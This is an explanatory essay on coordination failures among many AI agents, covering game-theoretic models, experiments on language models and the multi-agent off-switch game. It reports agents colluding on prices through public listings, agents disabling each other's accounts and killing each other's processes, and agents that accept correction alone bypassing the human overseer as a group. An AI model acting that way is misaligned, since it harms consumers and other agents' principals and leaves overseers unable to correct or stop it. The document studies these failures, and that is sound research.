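# Coordination failures among many AI agents and organisations

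## Coordination between two parties and among many

A coordination failure occurs when the choices of a group's members do not fit together and leave the group worse off than it could have been. Game theorists have studied such failures among people and firms since the mid-twentieth century. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because companies deploy many AI agents (systems that use tools to take actions as well as answer questions), and these agents interact in markets and shared software. Much of the theory about working safely with AI, however, describes one person and one machine.

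Two players are enough to see how a failure comes about. Suppose two companies each run an agent that handles orders, and each agent must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep an old file format or move to a new one. The new format saves a great deal of work if both use it and is useless to an agent that moves alone. The old one gives a dependable result either way. The payoffs might look like this, with the first agent's payoff written first:

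| | Second agent moves | Second agent stays |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent moves** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent stays** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agents prefer the top-left cell, but they can still fail to reach it. If the first agent thinks the second will move with probability p, moving is worth 4p on average and staying is worth 3, so moving is better only when p is above three quarters. If both agents want the new format but each is only 70% confident that the other will move, both will stay where they are.

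An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Both agents moving is an equilibrium, since an agent that backed out would drop from 4 to 3. Both staying is also an equilibrium, since an agent that moved alone would drop from 3 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, moving with probability three quarters. Each earns 3 on average, and the two end up with different formats three times in eight.

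A coordination failure can be stable or unstable. When the formats clash, the agent that moved alone has a reason to change its choice as soon as it sees what happened. When both agents stay, neither has a reason to move alone, even though each gets 3 and could have had 4. To reach the better outcome, they have to move together, or at least each has to become confident enough that the other will move.

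### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of AI groups by how much the agents' goals overlap and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. Hammond and colleagues define "same" strictly. Teammates who win or lose together have identical goals, whereas two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetrical ones. The file-format game narrowly fails to meet this definition, because a clash is worse for the agent that moved than for the agent that stayed. But they also allow for miscoordination between agents whose interests largely coincide, such as two self-driving cars for which a crash would be far worse than a short delay. This looser definition is the practical one, and it requires only that the agents' goals are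 compatible and that none has to give up anything important for the group to do well.

They tested this in a small experiment with traffic rules. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention for letting an emergency vehicle through (pull over to the right) and another on an Indian convention (pull over to the left). Either rule would have worked if both cars had followed it. Another model then described road scenes to both copies. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The sample is small, and separating the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of conflicting rules would have required a pair trained on the same country's rules. Still, incompatible conventions are by far the most likely explanation for such a large gap.

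Hammond and colleagues define conflict as a failure among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. It occurs when the outcome is off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no agent can gain without another losing. By this definition, war is a conflict, and so is overfishing a lake, even if nobody quarrels. The term does not apply when one party's gain is always another's loss, because every outcome is then on the frontier.

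AI agents with the same owner can still come into conflict if their goals differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, at first unaware of one another. The agents disabled each other's accounts and killed each other's processes. With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, however, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

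Some losses, though, come from conflicting interests rather than failed coordination. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beach road, worth 2, with a penalty if both pick the same route. Each car does best with the motorway to itself, but only one can have it, so the best average is 4, with one car getting 6 and the other 2. The drop from 6 to 4 comes from the conflict of interests. If both cars take the motorway, the average falls below 4, and only that further loss is a coordination failure.

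Even then, whether the group has failed depends on the measure. An average lets one passenger's gain offset another's loss, but the Pareto frontier does not. The car that gives way to end the jam gets a payoff of 2, less than it got in the jam, so by the Pareto test the jam is a failure only if the cars can take turns or toss a coin. Anyone who reports that a group of agents "failed" should name the measure they used.

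Collusion is successful coordination that harms people outside the group or defeats the purpose of keeping the parties separate. Price-fixing is the textbook case. Several proposals for making AI safe also depend on agents not cooperating. For instance, when one model checks another's work, the check is useless if the checker sides with the model it checks. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI systems, which may communicate in ways very different from ours.

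Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost and the aim of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. A shared price suggests collusion only if it stays well above cost, because fierce competition also drives identical sellers to a single price, close to cost. Whether or not the agents colluded, anything they can all read may serve as a channel.

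Fixing one kind of failure can cause another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that agents which readily defer to a group are more likely to collude on a large scale, while competitive training may teach agents to exploit and fight each other. Anderson's evidence includes incidents from 2026 in which agents worked together when their developers had meant them to work independently. Some of that behaviour would have counted as a success in an experiment that measured only how well agents cooperate.

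### What two-party theories assume

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A two-party (or dyadic) framework is a theory or test for exactly two parties, usually one principal and one agent. Such frameworks tend to share four assumptions, which are not always stated: there is one principal, so nobody else's wishes compete; there is one agent, so a bad result is easy to trace; correction comes from one source; and each side can learn how the other reacts, because the other changes little in the meantime.

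Three of these frameworks have been particularly influential. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot unsure of what a human wants has a reason to defer to correction and leave its off switch working, provided the human chooses well enough. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models learning one person's preferences as a game in which human and robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build shared understanding. One person presents an utterance and the other gives evidence of having understood it, until both believe the understanding is good enough for their purpose.

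The off-switch paper leaves adding a second human to future work, and the robot paper on learning preferences mentions a group of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. Clark and Brennan make the broader claim that all collective action rests on common ground, though they develop their model for a conversation between two people.

Tracing the causes of outcomes, learning from them and correcting agents may all be harder in groups. Hammond and colleagues point out that when several agents learn at once, it can be unclear whose action produced a good or bad result, which undermines both tracing and learning. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that are individually corrigible, meaning willing to wait for and accept human correction or shutdown, can become incorrigible as a group.

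Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, offer a sympathetic reason why so much research started with one person and one machine: getting an AI system to do what even a single human wants is hard enough. But they doubted that this simple case would last. Outsiders will want a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, so it will have more than one principal. There will also be many systems, because the creators can sell copies and rivals can build their own.

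It is less clear whether this calls for new theory. An optimist can argue that once each person has a reliable machine, people will coordinate by ordinary means, as governments did when they agreed in 1987 to ban ozone-destroying chemicals, fourteen years after scientists discovered the problem. But a pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped throw the American stock market into turmoil. Critch and Krueger leave the question open but recommend working on the harder cases early. That seems right, if only because machines can interact much faster than governments can negotiate.

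### Four arrangements

Critch and Krueger classify cases by whether they involve one or many humans and one or many AI systems. This is a good start, but the case with many of both needs to be split further by whether anyone has authority over all the principals.

**One principal with many agents.** A company might divide a software project among twenty agents because the work is too complex for one, or so that the others can carry on if one fails. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, classes this as a single-principal session even if an agent assigns the tasks. Trust is comparatively easy here because each agent can assume that the others follow the same policies, one organisation holds the logs, and somebody has the authority to stop everything.

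Groups of agents differ most in how much their members depend on each other, which cannot be inferred from the number of agents alone. When Anthropic had 45 agents search software for security flaws, an agent that missed one did no direct damage to the others' work. But when agents had to build a single computer game together, those running on older models repeatedly made conflicting changes and then abandoned them.

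**Many principals with one agent.** A department or a family may share one assistant. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a separate utility function, a numerical measure of what that user wants, so one action can help some users and harm others, and the agent has to arbitrate. A second person in the conversation is a principal only if the agent must also serve that person's wishes, not if they merely supply facts. Users may also have a motive to misstate what they want, which *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies.

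Sometimes many principals each have their own agent, as when personal assistants try to arrange a meeting. Sourbut and colleagues call these situations delegation games. They distinguish the problem of control, whether each agent acts as its own principal would like, from the problem of cooperation, whether the agents do well together. Completely solving the control problem may achieve almost nothing if the agents don't cooperate well.

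Agents can serve their principals faithfully and still leave them all badly off. In a made-up example, two agents can each share a resource or grab it. If both share, each principal gets 100. If both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, its principal gets 101 and the other gets nothing. Grabbing earns one point more whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to grab, and each principal ends up with 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in games of this sort the loss can come arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. Their model assumes that every principal has exactly one agent and takes no action personally, so principals who could contact each other directly might do better.

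An employer, a platform or a court could also fine an agent two points for grabbing, which would make sharing the better choice whatever the other agent did.

**Organisations with no common authority.** In this case, nobody can impose the fine. The organisations may have different goals, safety policies and tolerance for risk, and *MPAC* adds that some may have an incentive to misreport what their agents are doing. It therefore requires records that let each principal independently check who decided what, and using what information. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single principal only if it is united enough to behave like one, and they leave open how to tell. An entry that reads "the company" may therefore cover two departments that want different things.

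The same five things are worth writing down for each arrangement before applying any theory or starting any experiment, though what to look for depends on the arrangement.

| | One principal, many agents | Many principals, one agent | Many principals, an agent each | Organisations with no common authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Each agent's instructions, and whether all of them can be met | Each user's aims, and where they collide | Each principal's aims, and how closely its agent follows them | Each organisation's aims, and its reasons to misreport |
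| **Shared resources** | Files, tools, computing budget | The agent's time and memory | Roads, calendars, stocks of goods | Markets and networks that nobody manages for all |
| **Channels** | Messages, and every file that several agents can read | What each user tells the agent, and what the others can see | Private messages, public prices and listings | Official contacts, direct contact between agents, public signals |
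| **Authority** | Who can stop or redirect all the agents | Whose instruction wins in a disagreement | Who sets rules for everyone, and with what penalties | What each can stop on its own, and which agreements bind it |
| **Dependence** | Which agents need another's output | Whether serving one user undoes work for another | Whether one agent's result turns on another's choice | Whether one organisation's safety or income turns on another's conduct |

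A result about one person and one machine may not hold in a different arrangement, so it needs to be checked there, and if it fails, the failed assumption needs to be identified. Often that assumption concerns goals, channels or authority. But some of the difficulty comes from the number of parties alone, and would remain even if every agent were competent and wanted the same thing.

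## What the number of parties changes by itself

When sixteen agents each write one part of a program, the program may run only as well as its worst part. All sixteen want it to run, but careful work on one part is wasted if another part is poor, so each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other fifteen to do. Economists study this problem with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort level without knowing the others' choices, then receives a reward based on the lowest effort anyone chose, minus an amount that grows with the player's own effort.

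### When everyone has to do their part

In a version with only two levels of effort, high and low, each player who chooses high effort gives up 1. They get back 2 if everyone else chooses it too, and nothing if even one player doesn't. High effort is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else chooses it is above 50%.

In a pair, "everybody else" is one player, who has to be more than 50% likely to make the effort. With 16 players, the chance that all 15 others make it has to be more than 50%. If they decide independently, each making the effort with probability p, that chance is p^15, which is above 50% only when p is above 0.5^(1/15), or about 95.5%. A player who is 90% sure of each of the others would therefore make the effort in a group of seven but not in a group of eight.

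With n players, making the effort is worthwhile only if p, the probability that each other player makes it, exceeds r^(1/(n−1)), where r is the cost of the effort divided by its benefit. A lower r makes coordination easier. With 16 players and a cost one-tenth of the benefit, p would need to exceed only about 86%.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal, especially for AI, because copies of one model given the same instructions may well all make the same choice. If they always did, the other fifteen would in effect be a single player, and the threshold would go back to 50%.

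Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students play the game with effort levels from 1 to 7. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives the details. In each round a student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. The students could not talk, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest choice.

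Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played for ten rounds. From the fourth round on, the lowest choice in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1. They understood the game well enough. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% of the students chose 7 straight away and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost of effort, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

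The experimenters then put students from these same large groups into pairs. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached 7, although their members had just seen a large group collapse. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend, so some of the lasting pairs' success must come from meeting the same person again. In a lasting pair, a student can choose a high number for a few rounds to bring the partner along. In a group of 16, doing so lowers the student's earnings just as much but has no effect unless every other low chooser also chooses a higher number.

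*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects these results and those of later experiments that used variants of the game. The table gives the lowest choice in each group in the fifth round.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
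| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The steepest fall comes with the third player. It is larger than the arithmetic suggests, since a third player raises the required confidence only from 50% to 71%. One possible reason is that a member of a pair who sees a number lower than their own knows who chose it, while a member of a trio may not. The groups came from different experiments, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the direction is fairly clear. Di Girolamo (2015) later also found that groups of three coordinate better than groups of six.

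### Groups that start small

Large organisations do coordinate outside the laboratory, and Weber thought this might be because few of them start out large. To test this, Weber used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. In each of five control groups, all 12 players played together from the first round, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in all five groups.

Twelve other sessions began with two students. The rest joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had watched the earlier results, and everyone knew that they had. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier play.

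In all three groups with uninformed newcomers, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. The groups with informed newcomers did much better on the whole. In their first round with 12 members, the lowest choice was 7 in three groups, between 3 and 5 in three more, and 1 in the other three. Slow growth did not help when newcomers didn't know the group's history, even though the uninformed groups grew on the same schedule as five of the informed ones.

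So two groups of the same size, playing for the same money, can end up making very different choices depending on what their members have seen. The evidence is weaker than it might seem from 144 students, because members of a group influence one another and each group therefore counts as one observation. On that basis, the difference between the informed groups and the controls has a one-sided p-value of about 0.1. Group size also still mattered, since 24 of the 34 falls in the lowest choice came in a round when the group grew. In one session, the students came to expect the lowest choice to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and they caused the fall by acting on that expectation.

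In another experiment Weber describes, four managers decided how fast to add people to their groups. All four went too fast at first, and the lowest choice dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of 12 that held at 6 and 7. By analogy, a company adding agents to a project might show each new agent the record of what the others have done, and tell the others that the new agent has seen it.

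### When one volunteer is enough

If the sixteen agents share a server and all notice that its disk is filling up, any one of them could fix the problem by giving up some of its working time, but each would rather another agent did. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation, which differs from the minimum-effort game because one agent's contribution is enough for everybody.

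If anyone volunteers, every player gets a benefit B, and each volunteer loses c. If nobody volunteers, every player gets nothing. Having exactly one volunteer is an equilibrium, because the volunteer would be worse off stopping and the others would be worse off joining in. But there are sixteen such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and identical players who cannot communicate have no way to pick one. That leaves the equilibrium in which every player volunteers with the same probability p.

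For players to be willing to leave the matter to chance, volunteering and holding back must be worth the same to them:

B − c = B × (1 − (1 − p)^(n−1))

The bracket on the right is the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 players volunteers. Rearranging gives (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/B, so p = 1 − (c/B)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody volunteers is (1 − p)^n.

If the cost is one fifth of the benefit, each player in a pair volunteers 80% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 4%. Among 16 players, each volunteers about 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is about 18%.

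The average number of volunteers is about 1.6 in both cases, but it is more common for nobody to volunteer among sixteen players than in a pair. For any one player, the chance that nobody else will act is always 20%, because at that level volunteering and holding back are equally good. The disk fills up only if that player holds back too, and a player holds back 20% of the time in a pair and 90% of the time among sixteen.

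Each player's average payoff is also only B − c, the same as a volunteer's, so the players gain nothing from free riding. If someone named a volunteer, the job would always get done and the other fifteen would get the full B. A rota solves the problem for a group of any size, provided the agent whose turn it is does the work.

According to a summary in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments with people support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that the group fails more often. The 18% failure rate therefore describes the equilibrium and is a poor forecast of what people will do. If each of the sixteen volunteered only 18% of the time instead of 10%, the group would fail as rarely as the pair does.

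The prediction also depends on every volunteer bearing the full cost. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) analyses a version in which each volunteer's cost falls quickly as more players volunteer. Each player still has less reason to volunteer in a larger group, but if the cost is low enough to begin with, the chance that at least one does can rise with group size.

### Counting the links

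Agents that can talk may be able to avoid both problems by agreeing in advance on who does what. But the amount of talking also depends on the number of agents. If n peers all talk to each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 links between them, since each peer has n − 1 links and every link is shared by two peers. If one of them is the leader and everything goes through it, there are only n − 1 links.

| Members | Links among peers | Links through a leader |
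|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 32 | 496 | 31 |

Suppose each link independently has a 1% chance of carrying a misunderstanding. If 16 peers all deal directly with one another, the chance of at least one misunderstanding is 70%. If one of the 16 is the leader and the others deal only with the leader, the chance is 14%.

That comparison overstates the advantage of having a leader. Agents working on unrelated parts of a project have little to say to each other, so many of the 120 links may never be used. When messages go through a leader, each message between two other members has to cross two links, the leader has to read everything, and the whole group loses contact if the leader fails. A shared file that everyone reads needs only one connection per member, but each member then has to notice the entries that matter. A channel also doesn't guarantee agreement.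 Weber notes that large groups of people find coordination difficult even when they can communicate.

As agents are added, the number of possible outcomes grows faster than the number of links between them. Two agents with two options each can produce 4 combinations of choices, and sixteen such agents can produce 65,536. A developer may be able to test every combination for two agents but is unlikely to manage it for sixteen.

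### When larger groups do better

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of the best supply of anything its members all share, but this is too strong as a general rule. *Let George Do It*, which discusses the volunteer's dilemma, points out that when one person reports a hazard, everyone benefits, however many people there are. A large group can therefore get far more out of the same sacrifice, as long as somebody makes it.

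Redundancy is the clearest case. If an agent has a 30% chance of finding a particular security flaw, two agents searching independently will find it 51% of the time, and sixteen will find it almost always. The table compares this with the two games.

| What the group needs | Success with 2 | Success with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must succeed, and each does so 90% of the time | 81% | 19% |
| One must succeed, everyone tries, and each succeeds 30% of the time | 51% | 99.7% |
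| One must volunteer, at a fifth of the benefit, and each decides as in the equilibrium above | 96% | 82% |

The search for a flaw and the volunteer's dilemma both need only one success, but adding members makes that success more likely in the search and less likely in the volunteer's dilemma. The searchers all try, because someone has told them to or because trying is no burden, whereas each volunteer weighs the burden of acting and hopes somebody else will take it on. A company that can instruct all its agents to search should expect to benefit from redundancy. If each agent has its own budget to protect, or answers to a principal who does not want to pay, the volunteer's dilemma is the better guide.

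Averaging can help too. If sixteen estimates have independent errors, the typical error of their average is a quarter of a single estimate's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for copies of one model, the figure is still 73%. Adding independent voters makes a majority vote less accurate if each voter is wrong more often than right. Fifteen voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 79% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 21% of the time.

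A larger group also gives its members a choice of partners. If one agent in ten has a skill that another agent needs, the chance of finding it is 10% in a pair and 79% in a group of sixteen. An agent with fifteen possible partners can drop an unreliable one, while an agent in a pair would be left alone. Finding the right partner takes time and messages, though, and everyone may want the same one.

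The effect of group size depends most on how the members' work combines. In another set of experiments, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil based the reward on the group's median effort instead of the lowest, and the penalty for a choice grew with its distance from that median. Crawford reports that nearly all of these groups, which had 9 or 27 people, settled at their initial median. They didn't fall to the lowest effort, because one cautious person can greatly lower a group's minimum but barely change its median. They didn't rise to the best outcome either.

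In practice, a team that depends on its weakest member can often change the task, by letting a second agent redo a poor part or by designing the program so that one broken part doesn't stop the rest. It can also lower the cost of effort, which was enough to bring nearly all of the students in the large groups up to 7. If none of this is possible, a smaller team may be better, even if every additional agent is good.

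### The same games with language models

No published experiment seems to have repeated the central comparison between pairs and large groups with current language models in either game, though a few come close.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reports how 41 models with downloadable weights played the minimum-effort game. The cost of effort was half its benefit, as it was for the students. Of the results, 64% were within 20% of the best possible outcome, which no large group of students came close to. The number of players had no clear effect.

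Language models may still be subject to the problem. The smallest groups had six players, and human groups have mostly failed by that size, so the study could have missed an effect like the human one. The estimate for group size also pools this game with five others. Kumar and colleagues told the models that everyone would do best if all players chose 10, the highest effort. A second wording without that sentence made no clear difference, but they tested this only across all the games together.

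Some of the high scores may not reflect coordination. Several small models chose almost the maximum effort in this game, but they also took almost the maximum from a shared pool in another game, where taking the maximum was the worst choice for the group. They may just have been picking large numbers. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, so its members may have chosen alike for reasons that would not apply in a mixed group.

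In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of the best models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on both games. They assigned each model a public promise and checked whether the model kept it, which doesn't measure whether the group reached a good outcome. *Coopshift* (2026) varies how much a player loses by volunteering but always has three players, and the ten-round volunteer's dilemma in *M3-BENCH* (2026) always has five. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reports that agents helped less in an emergency when there were more bystanders, but the researchers had built those agents to imitate human psychology.

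Group size does affect language models in other tasks. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that in one guessing game, larger groups of models coordinated worse than smaller ones, and the gap was often wider than among people. An inexpensive experiment is still missing for the minimum-effort game and the volunteer's dilemma. It would give the same models the same payoffs in pairs, threes and groups of sixteen, and would include some groups that mix different models.

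## Whether AIs that accept human correction alone still do so together

An AI agent that has drafted a discount offer for a shop's customers can send it at once, ask the owner first, or drop the idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent decisions like this with a simple model called the off-switch game. A robot can act, which covers anything that bypasses the human, including disabling the off switch. It can wait, which means telling the human what it plans to do and letting the human approve or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. Acting brings the human a benefit u, which may be negative, and switching off brings 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know u.

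Suppose the robot thinks the offer has a 60% chance of earning the owner 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the owner knows which outcome will happen and chooses well, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the owner approves the offer when it would earn 10 and stops it when it would lose 10. With a human who always chooses well, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, but no better if the robot is already certain.

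People make mistakes, though, so a robot may have good reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler an off switch. In their model of a fallible human, the chance of approving an action worth u is 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where β measures the human's irrationality. If β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time. As β approaches 0, the human stops making mistakes, and when β is very large, the human chooses almost at random.

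Agrawal and colleagues derive a simple rule for a robot whose beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative to waiting is acting. Waiting changes the result only when the human blocks the action, so its advantage over acting is the average of −u/(1 + e^(u/β)). This expression equals e^(−u/2β) times an odd function, whose values at u and −u cancel. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(−u/2β) lowers its mean by σ²/(2β) and leaves it normal, up to a constant factor. The average of the odd function is zero when the new mean is zero, which happens when μ = σ²/(2β). The argument for negative μ is the mirror image, with switching off in place of acting.

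When σ and β are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a robot that expects its action to be worth 0.4 asks the human first, and one that expects 0.6 acts without asking. A robot asks more often when it is less certain and less often when its human is less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, so designers can't simply make robots as uncertain as possible.

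The result also depends on the robot having the right model of what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, it ignores the order to stop and causes a loss of 50. The average loss across all cases is therefore 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the robot can gain at most. A hard-coded stop command solved the problem in this example, but in another the robot took a route on which the human had no chance to give the command.

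### When the agents' effects add up

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents with one human overseer. The agents simultaneously choose whether to act, wait or switch off, without communicating. The human then decides which of the waiting agents may go ahead, and is more likely to pick a better combination than a worse one. Everyone receives the same payoff, so their goals do not conflict, although the agents may disagree about what the payoff will be.

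An agent counts as individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. A group counts as corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which any agent would rather act or switch off than wait. The definition covers only pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random.

In the simplest case, the total effect is the sum of each agent's effect, as it might be if two agents ran advertising campaigns in unrelated markets. Agents that accept correction alone then also accept it together. The human picks each combination of actions with probability proportional to e^(total/β). Because the total is a sum, this expression is a product with one factor for each agent, so the human in effect decides on each agent separately. The chance of approving agent i is 1/(1 + e^(−uᵢ/β)), the same as if agent i were alone.

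The other agents' contribution is therefore the same whether agent i acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out when agent i compares its options. An agent that would wait when alone also waits when there are others, whatever they do. The argument works for any number of agents and doesn't require normally distributed beliefs. If every agent strictly prefers to wait when alone, the only pure equilibrium is the one in which they all wait.

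### When one action changes the value of another

Now suppose the effects don't simply add up, and agent 2 is going to act. If the human turns agent 1 down, the payoff is u₂. If the human approves, the payoff is whatever the two actions produce together, f(u₁, u₂). Subtracting u₂ from both leaves a choice between 0 and

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

This is the one-agent game again, with z in place of u₁. Agent 1 waits only if it would have waited when playing alone with an action worth z. Agrawal and colleagues call this the marginal contribution principle, because z is what agent 1 adds to what agent 2 is already doing.

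In the example, the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. Agent 1 expects its own action to be worth 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so alone it would wait. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 expects to add 0.55, so it acts too. If agent 2 is in the same position, both acting is an equilibrium. Interference between the actions can have the opposite effect. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.6 would act alone, but if the two actions together were worth 0.15 less than their sum, it would expect to add only 0.45 when the other agent acts, and would wait.

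Agent 1 gains little by acting in this example, less than 0.02 when the standard deviation of its beliefs is 1. It would wait if the human approved actions worth 1 about 75% of the time instead of 73%. The example proves the guarantee can fail, but a small reward for waiting would restore it.

The failure is more serious in their other example. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. With σ and β again equal to 1, each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. The table gives the payoffs the agents expect, with agent 1's estimate first.

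| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent were off, each agent would wait, since waiting would give it 0.49 and acting 0.48. But switching itself off is never an agent's best choice, and once agent 1 rules that out for agent 2, acting is better for agent 1 whether agent 2 acts or waits. Agent 2 can work this out, and its best reply is to act too. So both act, although each expects a much better result if both wait.

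This is because an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The marginal contribution principle gives the same answer. Agent 1 expects to add 0.38 when agent 2 acts. But the split budget also reduces the variance of that contribution to 0.32, which lowers the threshold to 0.16.

However, the agents' beliefs are a little strange, because each campaign has only one true value, yet neither agent changes its mind despite knowing exactly what the other thinks. Copies of one model with the same sales data would be unlikely to disagree like this. Agents that had each seen data only on their own campaign might disagree, at least until they shared that data.

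### Which equilibrium counts

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a payoff table for two nations, though they note that it is not a direct example of their formal model. Each nation gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so both outcomes are equilibria, as in the file-format game.

A nation that acts loses twice as much if the other waits as it gains if the other acts. If the other acts with probability q, acting is better than waiting only when q is greater than 2(1 − q), or above two thirds. A nation with no idea what the other will do should wait.

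Waiting is both the better outcome and the less risky choice, so this pair counts as "collectively incorrigible" only because the definition includes every equilibrium, however unlikely. That makes sense as a safety standard, since an engineer who wants a guarantee has to rule out every equilibrium in which agents bypass the human. But it is a weak basis for predicting what the agents will do. The advertising example is stronger evidence that agents would bypass the human, because the only equilibrium there is for both to act.

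The number of nations could matter a lot, though Agrawal and colleagues don't extend the table beyond two. Suppose a nation faces ten others, and its payoffs when at least one of them acts are the same as when the other nation acts in the original table. If each of the ten acts independently with probability q, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − q)^10, which passes two thirds when q is just over 10%. A nation that thought each of the others was 90% likely to wait would be close to acting itself.

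This depends on one other nation acting being enough to make acting the better choice, and on the ten deciding independently. If all ten others had to act, each would have to be more than 96% likely to do so.

### Order, communication and the quality of oversight

If one nation in the table can visibly commit to waiting before the other decides, the other does best to wait too, and the bad equilibrium disappears. In the advertising example, the outcome depends on which agent commits first. If agent 1 commits to waiting, agent 2 does best to wait too, by 0.40 to 0.39. If agent 1 commits to acting, agent 2 acts. Agent 1 therefore waits, and so does agent 2. If agent 2 has to commit first, agent 1 will act whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 acts as well.

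Communication might be enough for the two nations, because neither would want to break an agreement to wait. A promise from agent 1 in the advertising example would be less credible, since agent 1 expects 0.41 from breaking it and 0.39 from keeping it. Sharing evidence about the campaigns would probably help more. Communication with the human doesn't always help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies one AI that knows things its human doesn't, and finds that limited communication between them can make the AI defer less.

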